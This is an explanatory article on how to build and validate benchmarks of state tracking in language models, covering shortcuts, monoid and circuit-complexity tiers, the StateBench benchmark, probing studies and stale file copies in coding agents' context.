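# Testing whether language models track state: how to build the benchmarks and check that they are valid

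## What state tracking is and how a model can seem to do it

State tracking is working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as where an object is after several moves, what value a variable holds after several assignments, or what a file contains after a day of edits. Language models need it to follow a story, a program or a long conversation. Good tests of state tracking are hard to write because a model can often reach the right answer by an easier method.

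Box 1 contains a key, Box 2 a cup and Box 3 a coin. Someone moves the key from Box 1 to Box 2, then the cup from Box 2 to Box 3, then the key from Box 2 to Box 1. What is in Box 1?

After the first move, Box 1 is empty, Box 2 holds the cup and the key, and Box 3 still holds the coin. The second move puts the cup with the coin in Box 3, leaving only the key in Box 2. The third move returns the key to Box 1 and leaves Box 2 empty, so the answer is the key.

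But the key is also what Box 1 held at the start, so a model that ignored all three moves and repeated the starting contents would be right. It is also the last object mentioned with Box 1, so a model that simply named the last object mentioned would be right too. Both rules fail on the other boxes. Box 2 ends up empty, but the starting contents give "the cup" and the last mention gives "the key". Box 3 ends up with the coin and the cup, and each rule gives only one of them.

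Published experiments have had this problem. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined an earlier study in which the text described seven beakers of coloured liquid and a series of pourings. Each instruction changed at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states in the test were the same as at the start. For this reason, *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "stateless" control, a mock system that answers only from the opening description.

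### States, updates and shortcuts

A *state* is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen or be asked next. In the example, it is the list of which objects are in which box. It leaves out who moved them and by what route. An *update* is one step that changes the state, such as a move, a swap or an assignment. Given a starting state q0 and updates m1 to mT in order, the task is to find qT, the state after the last update. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for long inputs, defines state tracking in these terms.

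Every step applies a rule of the form new state = δ(old state, update), where δ is a table with one entry for each pair of state and update. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that later states therefore depend only on the current state and the updates still to come, so anyone who knows the current state no longer needs the history.

A *hidden state* does not appear in the text, so a reader has to work it out from the updates. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and reply to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. The state here is the range of numbers still possible, which was 1 to 40 after the first two replies.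 The model had to work out that range for its third reply to be consistent.

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a test without working out the combined effect of the updates. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the updates in the test. In a program that only overwrites variables (x = 4, later x = 2), finding the last value mentioned with x solves the task completely. The same rule fails once the program contains x = x + 5 or swaps x with y. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well on overwrites, but their accuracy on increments and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A good score on overwrites is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles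 swaps.

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" in a different, precise sense, to mean a network that gets every state right with far fewer layers than there are updates. Such a network still composes the updates, but faster than one at a time. "Shortcut" keeps its first meaning below.

### Recall and pattern learning

Two other abilities are easy to confuse with state tracking. *Recall* is finding an answer that the text states directly. "Which object did the second move involve?" is a recall question, since one sentence of the story contains the answer. *Pattern learning*, as Yen and colleagues use the term, means inferring a tendency from many observations and using it to predict a new case. If the same person moved the key first in 80 stories out of 100, a reader can predict that this person will move the key first in the next story, but no single story establishes the tendency, and the prediction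 may be wrong.

Longer inputs affect recall, pattern learning and state tracking differently. For recall, there is more text to search. For pattern learning, there is more evidence, so a capable learner should improve. For state tracking, the amount to remember may not grow at all (there are still three boxes after a thousand moves), but each update is another chance for error, and one missed update can make everything after it wrong. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, nearly every model was almost perfect when the prompt contained no updates, which tests only recall. Smaller and older models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, could read the description but had trouble following the changes, and their performance dropped sharply at a tracking depth of two.

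### One pass through the network, and written reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. At each position, a layer gathers information from that position and the ones before it, then recomputes the position's list. The final layer's output at the last position gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a *single pass*.

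Information in a forward pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed in the sixth layer is available to later words only from the seventh layer on. Mozer and colleagues explain that a network that works out each state from the one before must therefore place each new state in a higher layer, until it runs out of layers. At one update per layer, a network with forty layers could handle about forty updates.

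A network can do better by merging updates with each other before it applies them to the state. It combines m1 with m2, m3 with m4 and so on, then merges the results in the same way, so that eight updates take three rounds instead of eight. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can follow any system with finitely many states in this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can still track only a limited number of updates. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a demanding case with 60 possible states and measured how many updates a single pass could handle before the running result became wrong. The limit was about 8 updates with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. That is well over one update per layer, so the networks were combining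 several at once.

*Written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, gets around the bound. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes is fed back into the first layer on the next pass. In the boxes example, the model might write "After move 1: Box 1 empty, Box 2 cup and key, Box 3 coin." It then needs only that line and the second move to work out the next state. After the last move, the final state is in the text, and the model only has to look it up to answer.

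Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each written token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning memory carried from one step to the next. They proved that an idealized transformer can follow any finite-state system if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a single pass cannot do this. Written steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the same intuition by counting the operations a transformer can do one after another. Without written steps, the network's depth caps that number, and T written steps raise the cap to T.

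Experiments by He and colleagues fit this closely. Their small models, when trained to write out each running result, were right every time on up to 128 updates. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, about what blind guessing among 60 states gives (0.017). They also put the problem in ordinary words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. It scored 0.62 on four updates and 0.29 on eight with its reasoning intact, but never above 0.030 without it.

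Reasoning in writing makes state tracking possible but not reliable. In the guessing game of Mozer and colleagues, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing noted down 42 as its number, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. A score obtained with written reasoning measures the model together with its notes, while a score obtained without it measures what the model can do in a single pass.

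### Three claims that a score may support

Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of box questions correctly. People use scores like this to support claims that differ greatly in strength and need different evidence.

The *accuracy claim* is that the model correctly answers questions like those tested. To support it, the model must score well on new questions of the same kind that it cannot have seen in training. Its score must also be compared with the scores of simple rules on those questions, since 62.7% is weak evidence if repeating the starting contents also scores 62.7%. Even if the claim is true, it does not cover longer histories or other kinds of update.

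The *same-state claim* is that the model answers correctly for any history that leads to the same state. For example, if the key, the cup and the coin start in their original boxes and the only move is the cup from Box 2 to Box 3, the boxes end up exactly as they did after the three moves above. Every question about what the boxes contain then has the same answer in both stories, and this remains true if the same further moves are added to both. To support the claim, a tester builds pairs of histories that differ in their text but end in the same state, and checks that the model gives the same answers for both. The tester also needs pairs that end in different states, because a model that gave one fixed answer to everything would pass the first check. A single clear failure refutes the claim, but no finite set of pairs can establish it for every history.

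A model can satisfy the accuracy claim and still lack a coherent representation of state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers compared the continuations the models allowed after different routes, they found nothing like a coherent map of Manhattan, and the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers added detours.

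The *internal-state claim* is that the model holds a state in its activations (the numbers computed inside the network) and updates it. Scores on answers alone cannot establish this. One source of evidence is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given fact, such as the location of the key, from the activations. But Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) stress in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they overwrite some activations with those from a different input and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

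A model can answer correctly without keeping an internally updated state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, probed CodeLlama-13B at the last word before its answer to a question about a box. Probes for the contents of that box were right nearly 90% of the time, against about 50% by chance. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The model gathered the information about one box when it reached the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes as it read. Li and colleagues found a different method in models trained to follow shuffles, which merged the shuffles in groups, as described above, and showed no sign of stepping through one arrangement after another.

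Knowing how a model tracks state helps predict its failures. Tang and colleagues used what they learned about the mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, then confirmed that those errors occurred. Someone who only wants right answers to a familiar kind of question may not care about the mechanism.

### Three meanings of "pattern matching"

When a model fails one of these tests, critics often say that it was "only pattern matching". That phrase can refer to at least three different faults, and a test that rules out one may not rule out the others.

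A model can seem to track state when it is reproducing memorized text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer requires only counting the days. Nine models, tested without extended reasoning, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. This pattern is hard to explain unless the models were recalling memorized answers.

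A model can also seem to track state by relying on a single word that reveals the answer. In the beaker study that Kim and Schuster re-examined, the word "Drain" in an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals that the beaker ends up empty, whatever it held before. Testing the model on new, unpublished stories would not prevent this, because the word reveals the answer in those stories too.

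The third meaning is using a rule that reads only part of the input. Both rules in the opening example are of this kind, and so is the mechanism that Tang and colleagues found for removals. The model gives the removed object a tag that suppresses it globally, instead of recording that it has left one particular box. Partial rules can also be more refined. Among the models that Li and colleagues trained on shuffles, some first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and only then looked for the exact one. Balancing the vocabulary doesn't stop such rules from working, so the tester has to write histories in which the neglected part of the input changes the answer.

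Some researchers use "pattern matching" in a much less critical sense. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes it as "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism" and as the way neural networks, including human brains, solve problems in general. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines it formally as replacing one fragment of input with another after seeing the two behave alike in the same contexts. In the boxes world, such a learner might notice that two histories had always led to the same answers and start to treat them as interchangeable. This meets part of what the same-state claim requires, but only for the substitutions that the learner's past examples support. Saying that a model is pattern matching therefore does little to settle whether it tracks state, unless we also specify which rule it follows.

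### Why it matters for agents that edit files

Coding agents are language models that read, change and run a software project's files over hundreds of steps, and they face the boxes problem in real work. When an agent reads a file, a copy stays in its context, the text it carries from step to step. If the agent later edits the file, the old copy remains. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a function for loading settings, then rewrites it to raise an error when a setting is missing. The earlier copy still shows a function that never raises an error. An agent that quotes this copy recalls the text perfectly but is wrong about the program, the same mistake as repeating the box's starting contents.

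Yu and colleagues measured how much of this material builds up by running Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 long programming tasks and examining its context at 403 points just before it made edits. They found that 73.4% of the tokens in the context were not needed for the rest of the task. Most of those were copies that a later edit had made false, and these stale copies made up just over half of the whole context. Of the material the agent did need, 58.5% was missing. These figures describe what the context contained and do not show how often it misled the model. *MemTrace* (2026) uses the term "task-state drift" for when an agent's picture of the project no longer matches the project itself. The agent can always reopen a file instead of relying on tracking, but it must keep track of its own edits to identify which copies are out of date.

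## Choosing a task whose difficulty is known

A test designer's first decision is what the updates do, because that decides whether a shortcut exists. Three short programs show how much it matters. The first only overwrites:

```
x = 4
y = 7
x = 2
y = 9
x = 6
```

The last-value rule from the previous section works here and gives 6 for x. The next program adds to a counter that returns to 0 after 9 (the % sign gives the remainder after division):

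```
x = 4
x = (x + 5) % 10
x = (x + 3) % 10
x = (x + 9) % 10
```

Here x ends at 1, since 4 + 5 + 3 + 9 = 21. No single line contains the answer, and anyone who misses a line gets it wrong. But the additions can come in any order, so a reader can total them without working out what x was halfway through. The last program swaps:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
```

After one swap the values are 2, 1, 3, and after both they are 2, 3, 1. Reversing the order of the swaps gives 3, 1, 2, which changes the final value of every variable. The last line that mentions b does not contain b's value. Some of the models that Li and colleagues trained checked whether the number of swaps was odd or even, but that is not enough to determine the values either. For long series of swaps among five or more variables, nobody knows a rule as simple as "take the last write" or "add everything up".

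It is easy to misjudge which kind of update a story contains. The moves in the earlier story of the key, the cup and the coin are overwrites, though they look like a shuffle. Each move names an object and the box it goes to, so the last move that names the key gives the key's location. To find what a box contains, a reader can apply this rule to every object in turn. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that the box format of Kim and Schuster is not one of the hardest state-tracking problems, but a close variant is. In the variant, five people each hold a coin and trade with one another, and a move such as "Alice and Carl trade coins" does not mention what either of them holds afterwards.

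### Word problems and monoids

To compare update rules in general, mathematicians ignore the state and study how updates combine. Two updates in a row always have the same effect as a single update. For example, "add 5" followed by "add 3" is "add 8", and "write 4" followed by "write 2" is "write 2". The two swaps above combine into a rotation of three values.

A *monoid* is a set of updates that contains all such combinations and an update that does nothing (the identity). Combining updates must also be associative, meaning that merging m1 with m2 and then adding m3 gives the same result as merging m2 with m3 and putting m1 in front. Updates applied in sequence always have this property, even when their order matters, and the pairwise merging described earlier depends on it.

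Merrill and colleagues give the example of a room with one light switch. Each update is either 0, which does nothing, or 1, which flips the switch. Updates combine by addition modulo 2, so 1 followed by 1 is 0. The series 0011 reduces to 0, so the light ends as it started.

A *word problem* is the task of finding the single update equivalent to a sequence of updates. (In algebra, a "word" is a sequence of elements.) Applying that update to the starting state gives the final state, so tracking any world with finitely many states is a word problem on some monoid. Its difficulty depends on the monoid's structure.

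Some monoids are *groups*, meaning that every update has an inverse that undoes it. Swaps form a group, and so do additions on a wrapping counter. Overwrites do not, because they erase the old value.

### Four tiers of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced the StateBench benchmark in November 2026. StateBench sorts word problems into four tiers and relies on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. They proved that every finite monoid can be built from a few kinds of simple parts in a cascade, where each part reacts to the incoming update and to the current state of the parts before it. This resembles factoring a number into primes, except that the factors are not unique.

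Systems in the *r-trivial* tier can be built entirely from registers that can change only once. The register's monoid, U1, has two elements, 1 (do nothing) and 0, and anything combined with 0 gives 0. A system in this tier can never return to a state it has left. In programming, this tier covers constants such as `let x = 4`.

The *aperiodic* tier uses a part called the flip-flop, U2, with elements 1, a and b. Combining a and b gives whichever came later, as in overwriting. "Aperiodic" means that repeating the same update eventually stops having any effect (for every x there is an n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹). For example, writing 4 twice has the same effect as writing it once, whereas flipping a switch changes its state every time.

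The *soluble* tier adds counters that wrap around at a prime number p (written Z_p), which cover updates such as `x = x + 5`. The *general finite* tier contains every finite monoid, including those built from groups that do not break down into counters. Swapping variables belongs to this tier. Each tier contains all the easier ones.

The tiers also correspond to classes of circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. In the classes below, the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length.

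- AC0 circuits have a fixed depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs.
- ACC0 circuits also have gates that count modulo a fixed number.
- TC0 circuits have a fixed depth and threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 circuits use gates with two inputs, but their depth may grow as the logarithm of the input length.

| Tier | Typical update | Building blocks | Circuit class |
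|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | write-once register (U1) | within AC0 |
| aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | flip-flop (U2) | AC0 |
| soluble | `x = x + 5` | flip-flop and counters (Z_p) | ACC0, and TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| general finite | `x, y = y, x` | all of these and non-commutative simple groups | NC1 |

The StateBench researchers prove that a fixed number of layers can handle additions of any length in an idealized transformer, where each attention head averages equally over the positions that match best. For a counter modulo p, the network first counts the number of times c_r that each increment r has occurred so far. It then reduces each c_r modulo p, multiplies it by r, adds up the results and reduces the sum modulo p. This takes eight layers for any input length, and it works only because the order of the additions doesn't matter. Overwriting is easier still, since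 a single layer can attend to the most recent write.

Liu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for transformers in 2022, with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the number of updates. They also found that two layers are enough to track a walker who moves left or right along a line of positions and stays put when blocked by a wall at either end, even though the order of the moves matters. So a task is not necessarily hard just because order matters, and a designer also has to know the structure of the monoid.

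### Why swaps of five objects are the standard hard case

The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form a group called S5. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the word problem for S5, and for every other non-solvable group, is NC1-complete, so a very simple conversion turns any problem in NC1 into a question about rearrangements. A fixed-depth circuit that could track every series of swaps of five objects could therefore also evaluate Boolean formulas and simulate any finite-state system.

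A group is solvable if it can be broken down in stages into groups where the order of operations does not matter. The rearrangements of three or four objects form solvable groups, but the rearrangements of five do not. A 1992 theorem, restated in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), places the word problem of every solvable group in TC0. Five is therefore the smallest number of objects for which the known fixed-depth methods fail.

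The same structure appears in less artificial tasks. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey of the theory, phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" resemble a series of permutations, because each relation roughly rearranges the people who might be meant. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chessboard is as hard as S5. They place a black rook and four black queens side by side and give a series of twelve legal moves that swaps two of these pieces and leaves everything else in place, so any series of swaps can be translated into chess moves.

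The chess result depends on using a notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move. Standard chess notation also identifies the type of piece, which may make tracking easier. A test designer can therefore accidentally make a task easier by adding a helpful word to each update.

Everything said so far about the hardness of S5 assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described the kind of lower bound needed for a proof as a central open problem. AI systems have since settled several old questions in complexity theory, but this does not appear to be one of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of an unreleased OpenAI model's results as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science,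 none of which separates TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that this proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The StateBench paper, also from November, still states TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

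If the assumption were false, fixed-depth threshold circuits (TC0) could track swaps. Transformers still might not be able to, because they may be capable of only part of what these circuits can do.

### From a proof to a trained model

Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that, unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the state of a non-solvable system at every input length. The result assumes that the transformer's width grows at most polynomially with input length and its numerical precision only logarithmically.

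The theorem rules out only a network that is right on every possible series, so it allows one that is right on nearly all of them. It also doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail, so it doesn't rule out a perfect score on a real test, which always has a longest question. And it applies only to a single pass, not to a model that writes down intermediate states.

Experiments in the same paper show that the gap can be wide. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, including S5, using random series of 100 updates. The possible series far outnumber the million or so seen in training, so the networks could not have memorized them all. On each system, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new series of the same length. A tester who used S5 with 100 updates and looked only at that score might conclude that a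 shallow transformer had overcome the theoretical limit.

The weakness showed when the test questions differed from those in training. With the light switch, accuracy fell as the share of flips moved away from the 50% seen in training, and it dropped sharply on longer series. The networks probably counted the flips and then checked whether the total was odd or even, so they made errors on totals that had never come up in training, even though the switch could only be "on" or "off". Recurrent networks, which carry a state from each step to the next, didn't have this problem, and neither did transformers trained to write out each state while attending mostly to recent text. A good test therefore needs both a difficult monoid and questions whose lengths and mixtures of updates differ from those in training.

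Merrill and colleagues tested the role of depth more directly. They compared three groups of 60 elements each, so that only the groups' structure would differ. Z60 is addition modulo 60. A4 × Z5 is solvable, but the order in which its elements are combined matters. A5, the smallest non-solvable group, consists of the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90% of entire sequences correct.

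A recurrent network with one layer handled all three groups at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers as the series for A5 got longer, as the theory predicts. So did Mamba and a related design, which are both state-space models. These networks also carry a running memory but update it in a simpler way. Merrill and colleagues proved that state-space models are confined to TC0 as well, although they look like recurrent networks.

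But transformers and state-space models also needed growing depth for A4 × Z5, which fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks may be unable to express everything in TC0, or that a fixed-depth solution may exist but training does not find it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, failure on swaps does not prove that a model has reached the TC0 limit, since the same networks had similar trouble on a task below that limit.

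### How StateBench matches its questions

If a model does well on overwrites and badly on swaps, the update rule may be the cause, or the swap questions may have been longer or had more variables. To rule out the second explanation, StateBench derives all four versions of a question from one source.

The source program belongs to the general finite tier. It has 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, each with a starting value, plus a temporary variable. Most of its assignments copy one variable to another, and three copies in a row make a swap (`t = a`, `a = b`, `b = t`). Between 1 and 64 other assignments write a new constant. A script then generates three versions of the program. The soluble version replaces each copy with an increment that produces the same value, the aperiodic version assigns that value directly, and the r-trivial version replaces every assignment with one that repeats the variable's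 starting value. The table shows a small example in which `a` starts at 3, `b` at 8 and `t` at 0, and the counter wraps around at 10.

| Step | General finite | Soluble | Aperiodic | r-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t = a` | `t = t + 3` | `t = 3` | `t = 0` |
| 2 | `a = b` | `a = a + 5` | `a = 8` | `a = 3` |
| 3 | `b = t` | `b = b + 5` | `b = 3` | `b = 8` |
| 4 | `a = 5` | `a = 5` | `a = 5` | `a = 3` |
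| Result | a = 5, b = 3, t = 3 | a = 5, b = 3, t = 3 | a = 5, b = 3, t = 3 | a = 3, b = 8, t = 0 |

The number of variables, the number of distinct values and the positions of the assignments stay the same across the versions. Each tier has 2,720 samples, which range from about 8 to 64,000 assignments. The median is 49, so an average over the whole set would mostly reflect short samples. Every sample comes with one correct final state and four wrong ones, and testers can offer these as choices or ask the model to write out the final state.

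StateBench also presents each sample in six kinds of text. One is plain code with integers. Four describe spreadsheet cells, coloured cubes, people moving between rooms, and status lights that change colour. The sixth imitates RULER, an existing test of long inputs, and scatters statements about "special magic numbers" through unrelated prose. In the spreadsheet version, a copying step reads "Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell". In the version with people, Taylor serves as the temporary variable and "moves to Bob's current location".

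The design is careful, but the questions test a little less than the tier names suggest. In the r-trivial tier, every assignment repeats the starting value, so nothing changes. A program that ignored the updates and answered from the opening lines would score 100%, and so would one that copied the last value mentioned. The tier is a useful control because it shows whether a model can still find a variable's value in a very long text of a given format, but a high score demonstrates recall, not state tracking. The aperiodic tier does contain changes, but a program can still solve it completely by taking the last write.

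The soluble tier requires arithmetic, so a model could find every relevant increment and still add them up wrongly. The general finite tier needs no arithmetic, but the model has to follow values from one variable to another.

The number of variables also matters, because swaps generate a non-solvable group only with five or more objects. With two or four variables, plus a temporary one that each swap overwrites, the copying steps can at most rearrange four values, and those rearrangements form a solvable group. Strictly speaking, only the general finite samples with 8 or 16 variables contain the hard case that gives the tier its name. Anyone who uses StateBench to make claims about that case should report those samples separately.

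### Sensitivity, and whether real code needs the harder tiers

Few people may need a model to follow thousands of swaps, so StateBench examined whether ordinary programs resemble the harder tiers. It measured *sensitivity*, the share of a program's steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In the overwriting program at the start of this section, only the last of the five lines affects the final value of x, whereas every line does in the adding program.

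In theory, the sensitivity of a word problem (here the number of steps that matter, not their share) grows more slowly than the number of updates n if the problem is aperiodic, and at least in proportion to n otherwise. The samples fit this pattern, with a median share of steps that matter of 0.08 in the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers, 0.76 in the soluble tier and 0.75 in the general finite tier.

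*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* then measures the same sensitivity on CRUXEval, a set of Python functions with inputs and their correct outputs, after unrolling the loops into straight sequences of steps. Sensitivity peaked at very low and very high values, with a spread in between. The paper takes this as a sign that understanding code requires more than following overwrites.

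That much is plausible, because a loop that adds up a list of numbers has high sensitivity, and keeping only the last write will not give its result. But the evidence doesn't support the paper's stronger suggestion that general finite state tracking matters for code. The soluble and general finite tiers have almost identical median sensitivity, so sensitivity cannot show which of the two a program resembles. The theoretical connection also concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas CRUXEval consists of individual short programs. The paper leaves open where such problems arise in natural data more broadly.

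Sensitivity helps predict difficulty within a tier. Among general finite samples, those with higher sensitivity were harder, even for models that could learn the task at their training lengths. Ordering the training samples by increasing sensitivity made almost no difference to most models and helped one type of transformer slightly.

### Results for models trained on the task

The researchers trained six kinds of network from scratch, each with 275 million parameters, on series of 8 to 256 assignments. They tested them on series of up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest in training. Two were transformers, one with a standard method of encoding word positions and one with none. Two were Gated DeltaNets, recurrent networks that keep a matrix of numbers as memory and revise it at every token. The other two were hybrids of transformer and Gated DeltaNet layers.

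The Gated DeltaNets and hybrids came in two versions. In the restricted version, an update can shrink or preserve a stored quantity but not reverse its sign (the eigenvalues are never negative). The extended version allows reversal, which makes it easy to represent a switch that flips back and forth.

The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic tasks at the training lengths. Without position encoding, they got worse as soon as sequences exceeded those lengths, while with it they kept working up to about ten times the training length. They never fully learned the general finite task, even at the training lengths. The Gated DeltaNets were perfect on the r-trivial, aperiodic and soluble tasks at all lengths. They were also perfect on the general finite task at the training lengths, but on longer sequences the restricted version failed immediately and the extended version kept working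 up to about ten times the training length. The hybrids performed much like their recurrent parts.

These results broadly agree with the theory, with some exceptions. Even a transformer with low-precision arithmetic can express every r-trivial task, but the trained transformers failed on long series in that tier, where repeating the starting value would have been enough. The extended Gated DeltaNet can in principle track any finite system indefinitely, but it stopped tracking accurately at around ten times the training length. Proofs that a solution exists show only that some setting of the network's weights would work, and training may settle on a different setting that does equally well on the training data.

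The restricted Gated DeltaNet unexpectedly solved the soluble tier, although an earlier proof had shown that such a network cannot even determine whether a series has an odd or even number of steps. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the proof's assumption that the network multiplies numbers exactly, whereas real hardware rounds. They construct a network whose memory alternates between two states purely because of rounding. For example, with numbers rounded to two decimal places, one update takes the pair (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16), and applying the same update again takes it back. The construction proves that such a solution exists, but not that the trained networks use it.

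### Results for pretrained and frontier models

Most language models have had no special training on such tasks. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid version of it, did well on the r-trivial tier. On the aperiodic tier they reached only about 90%, and their accuracy fell further as the inputs grew beyond the lengths used in pretraining. On the general finite tier, every open model tested, including several smaller ones, scored at chance (20% with five choices) at every length.

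Small models were close to perfect on r-trivial questions in the style of RULER, but close to chance when the same series of updates appeared as spreadsheet instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer inputs in the RULER style. Since these questions require only recall, the difference must come from the presentation. A tester using only the spreadsheet version would have seriously underestimated what the small models could do.

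For the pretrained models, the main results give each model's best score across the six formats. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can do the task at all, but it inflates the scores. If a model had a true accuracy of 50% in every format and answered 100 separate questions in each, each score would have a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the six would on average be about 6 points too high. The 90% on the aperiodic tier therefore somewhat overstates typical performance, but the finding on the general finite tier is stronger, because every model scored at chance even in its best format.

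The four frontier models mentioned earlier (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens on the soluble and general finite tiers. Long input alone does not explain the decline, because the versions have the same number of variables and assignments, and the same models could still find overwritten values in texts of similar length.

The frontier models had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five, so a score at chance in this test is close to zero. With eight variables, even a guesser who knew all eight final values, but not which variable held which, would be right only once in 40,320 attempts. If scoring requires the whole state to be correct, a model could also score close to zero while getting seven of the eight variables right.

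*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* calls these systems "reasoning LLMs", but does not specify, in the main text or the appendices, whether they could reason in writing before answering, how many tokens they could use, or whether they had tools. This omission is serious because a model that could run code would need only a short script to solve the integer version at any length. Without tools but with written reasoning, a model could record each state as it went, but 64,000 assignments would require an extremely long record, and the model might run out of tokens or start skipping steps. If the models had to answer immediately, the test measured what they could compute in a single forward pass.

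Each of these possibilities would give the decline a different cause, and the circuit results do not show which one is right. Those results apply only to a single pass, and even there the idealized transformer can solve the soluble tier, on which the frontier models also failed. Whatever the settings were, the finding is useful information about those four systems as the researchers ran them, but it is not evidence that the models had reached the limit that TC0 sets.

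## Writing questions that surface cues cannot answer

Even when the update rule is demanding, a model can answer a question without tracking state if the wording gives the answer away. For example, if a test asks where the eggs are after ten steps of a recipe, a model trained on thousands of recipes can answer "in the bowl" without following any of the steps. After finding that a model could answer most of the beaker questions without following the pourings, Kim and Schuster drew up four requirements to rule out such guesses.

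1. The states in the test should not resemble those that are common in training text. Eggs usually end up in bowls, but a brain or a book has no usual place among seven numbered boxes.
2. No single word or phrase should give the answer without the text before it. For this reason, the boxes task has no equivalent of the "Drain" instruction in the beaker study. "Remove the car from Box 0" empties the box only if the car was the only thing in it.
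3. Any examples that the model learns from, in training or in the prompt, should share few words with the test. Otherwise the model might learn a habit tied to one phrasing, such as leaving out every noun that follows "Remove".
4. The model should not be able to answer by filling slots. If a test story differs from a training story only in its nouns, the model can put the new nouns into the old answer.

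Existing collections of recipes and science texts could not guarantee these properties, so Kim and Schuster wrote a program to generate their stories.

### Rebuilding the boxes dataset

The recipe is short enough to follow by hand.

1. Choose 100 nouns for things that fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Kim and Schuster took words with a frequency above 27 in a list based on the British National Corpus.
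2. Fill seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, with at most three objects each and an expected number of two. Use each object only once. (Tang and colleagues, who built a later version, drew the number of objects from a Poisson distribution.)
3. Draw 12 operations at random, allowing only those that are possible in the current state. An operation puts new objects into a box, removes objects from a box, or moves objects from one box to another.
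4. Turn the opening state and the operations into English with fixed sentence templates.
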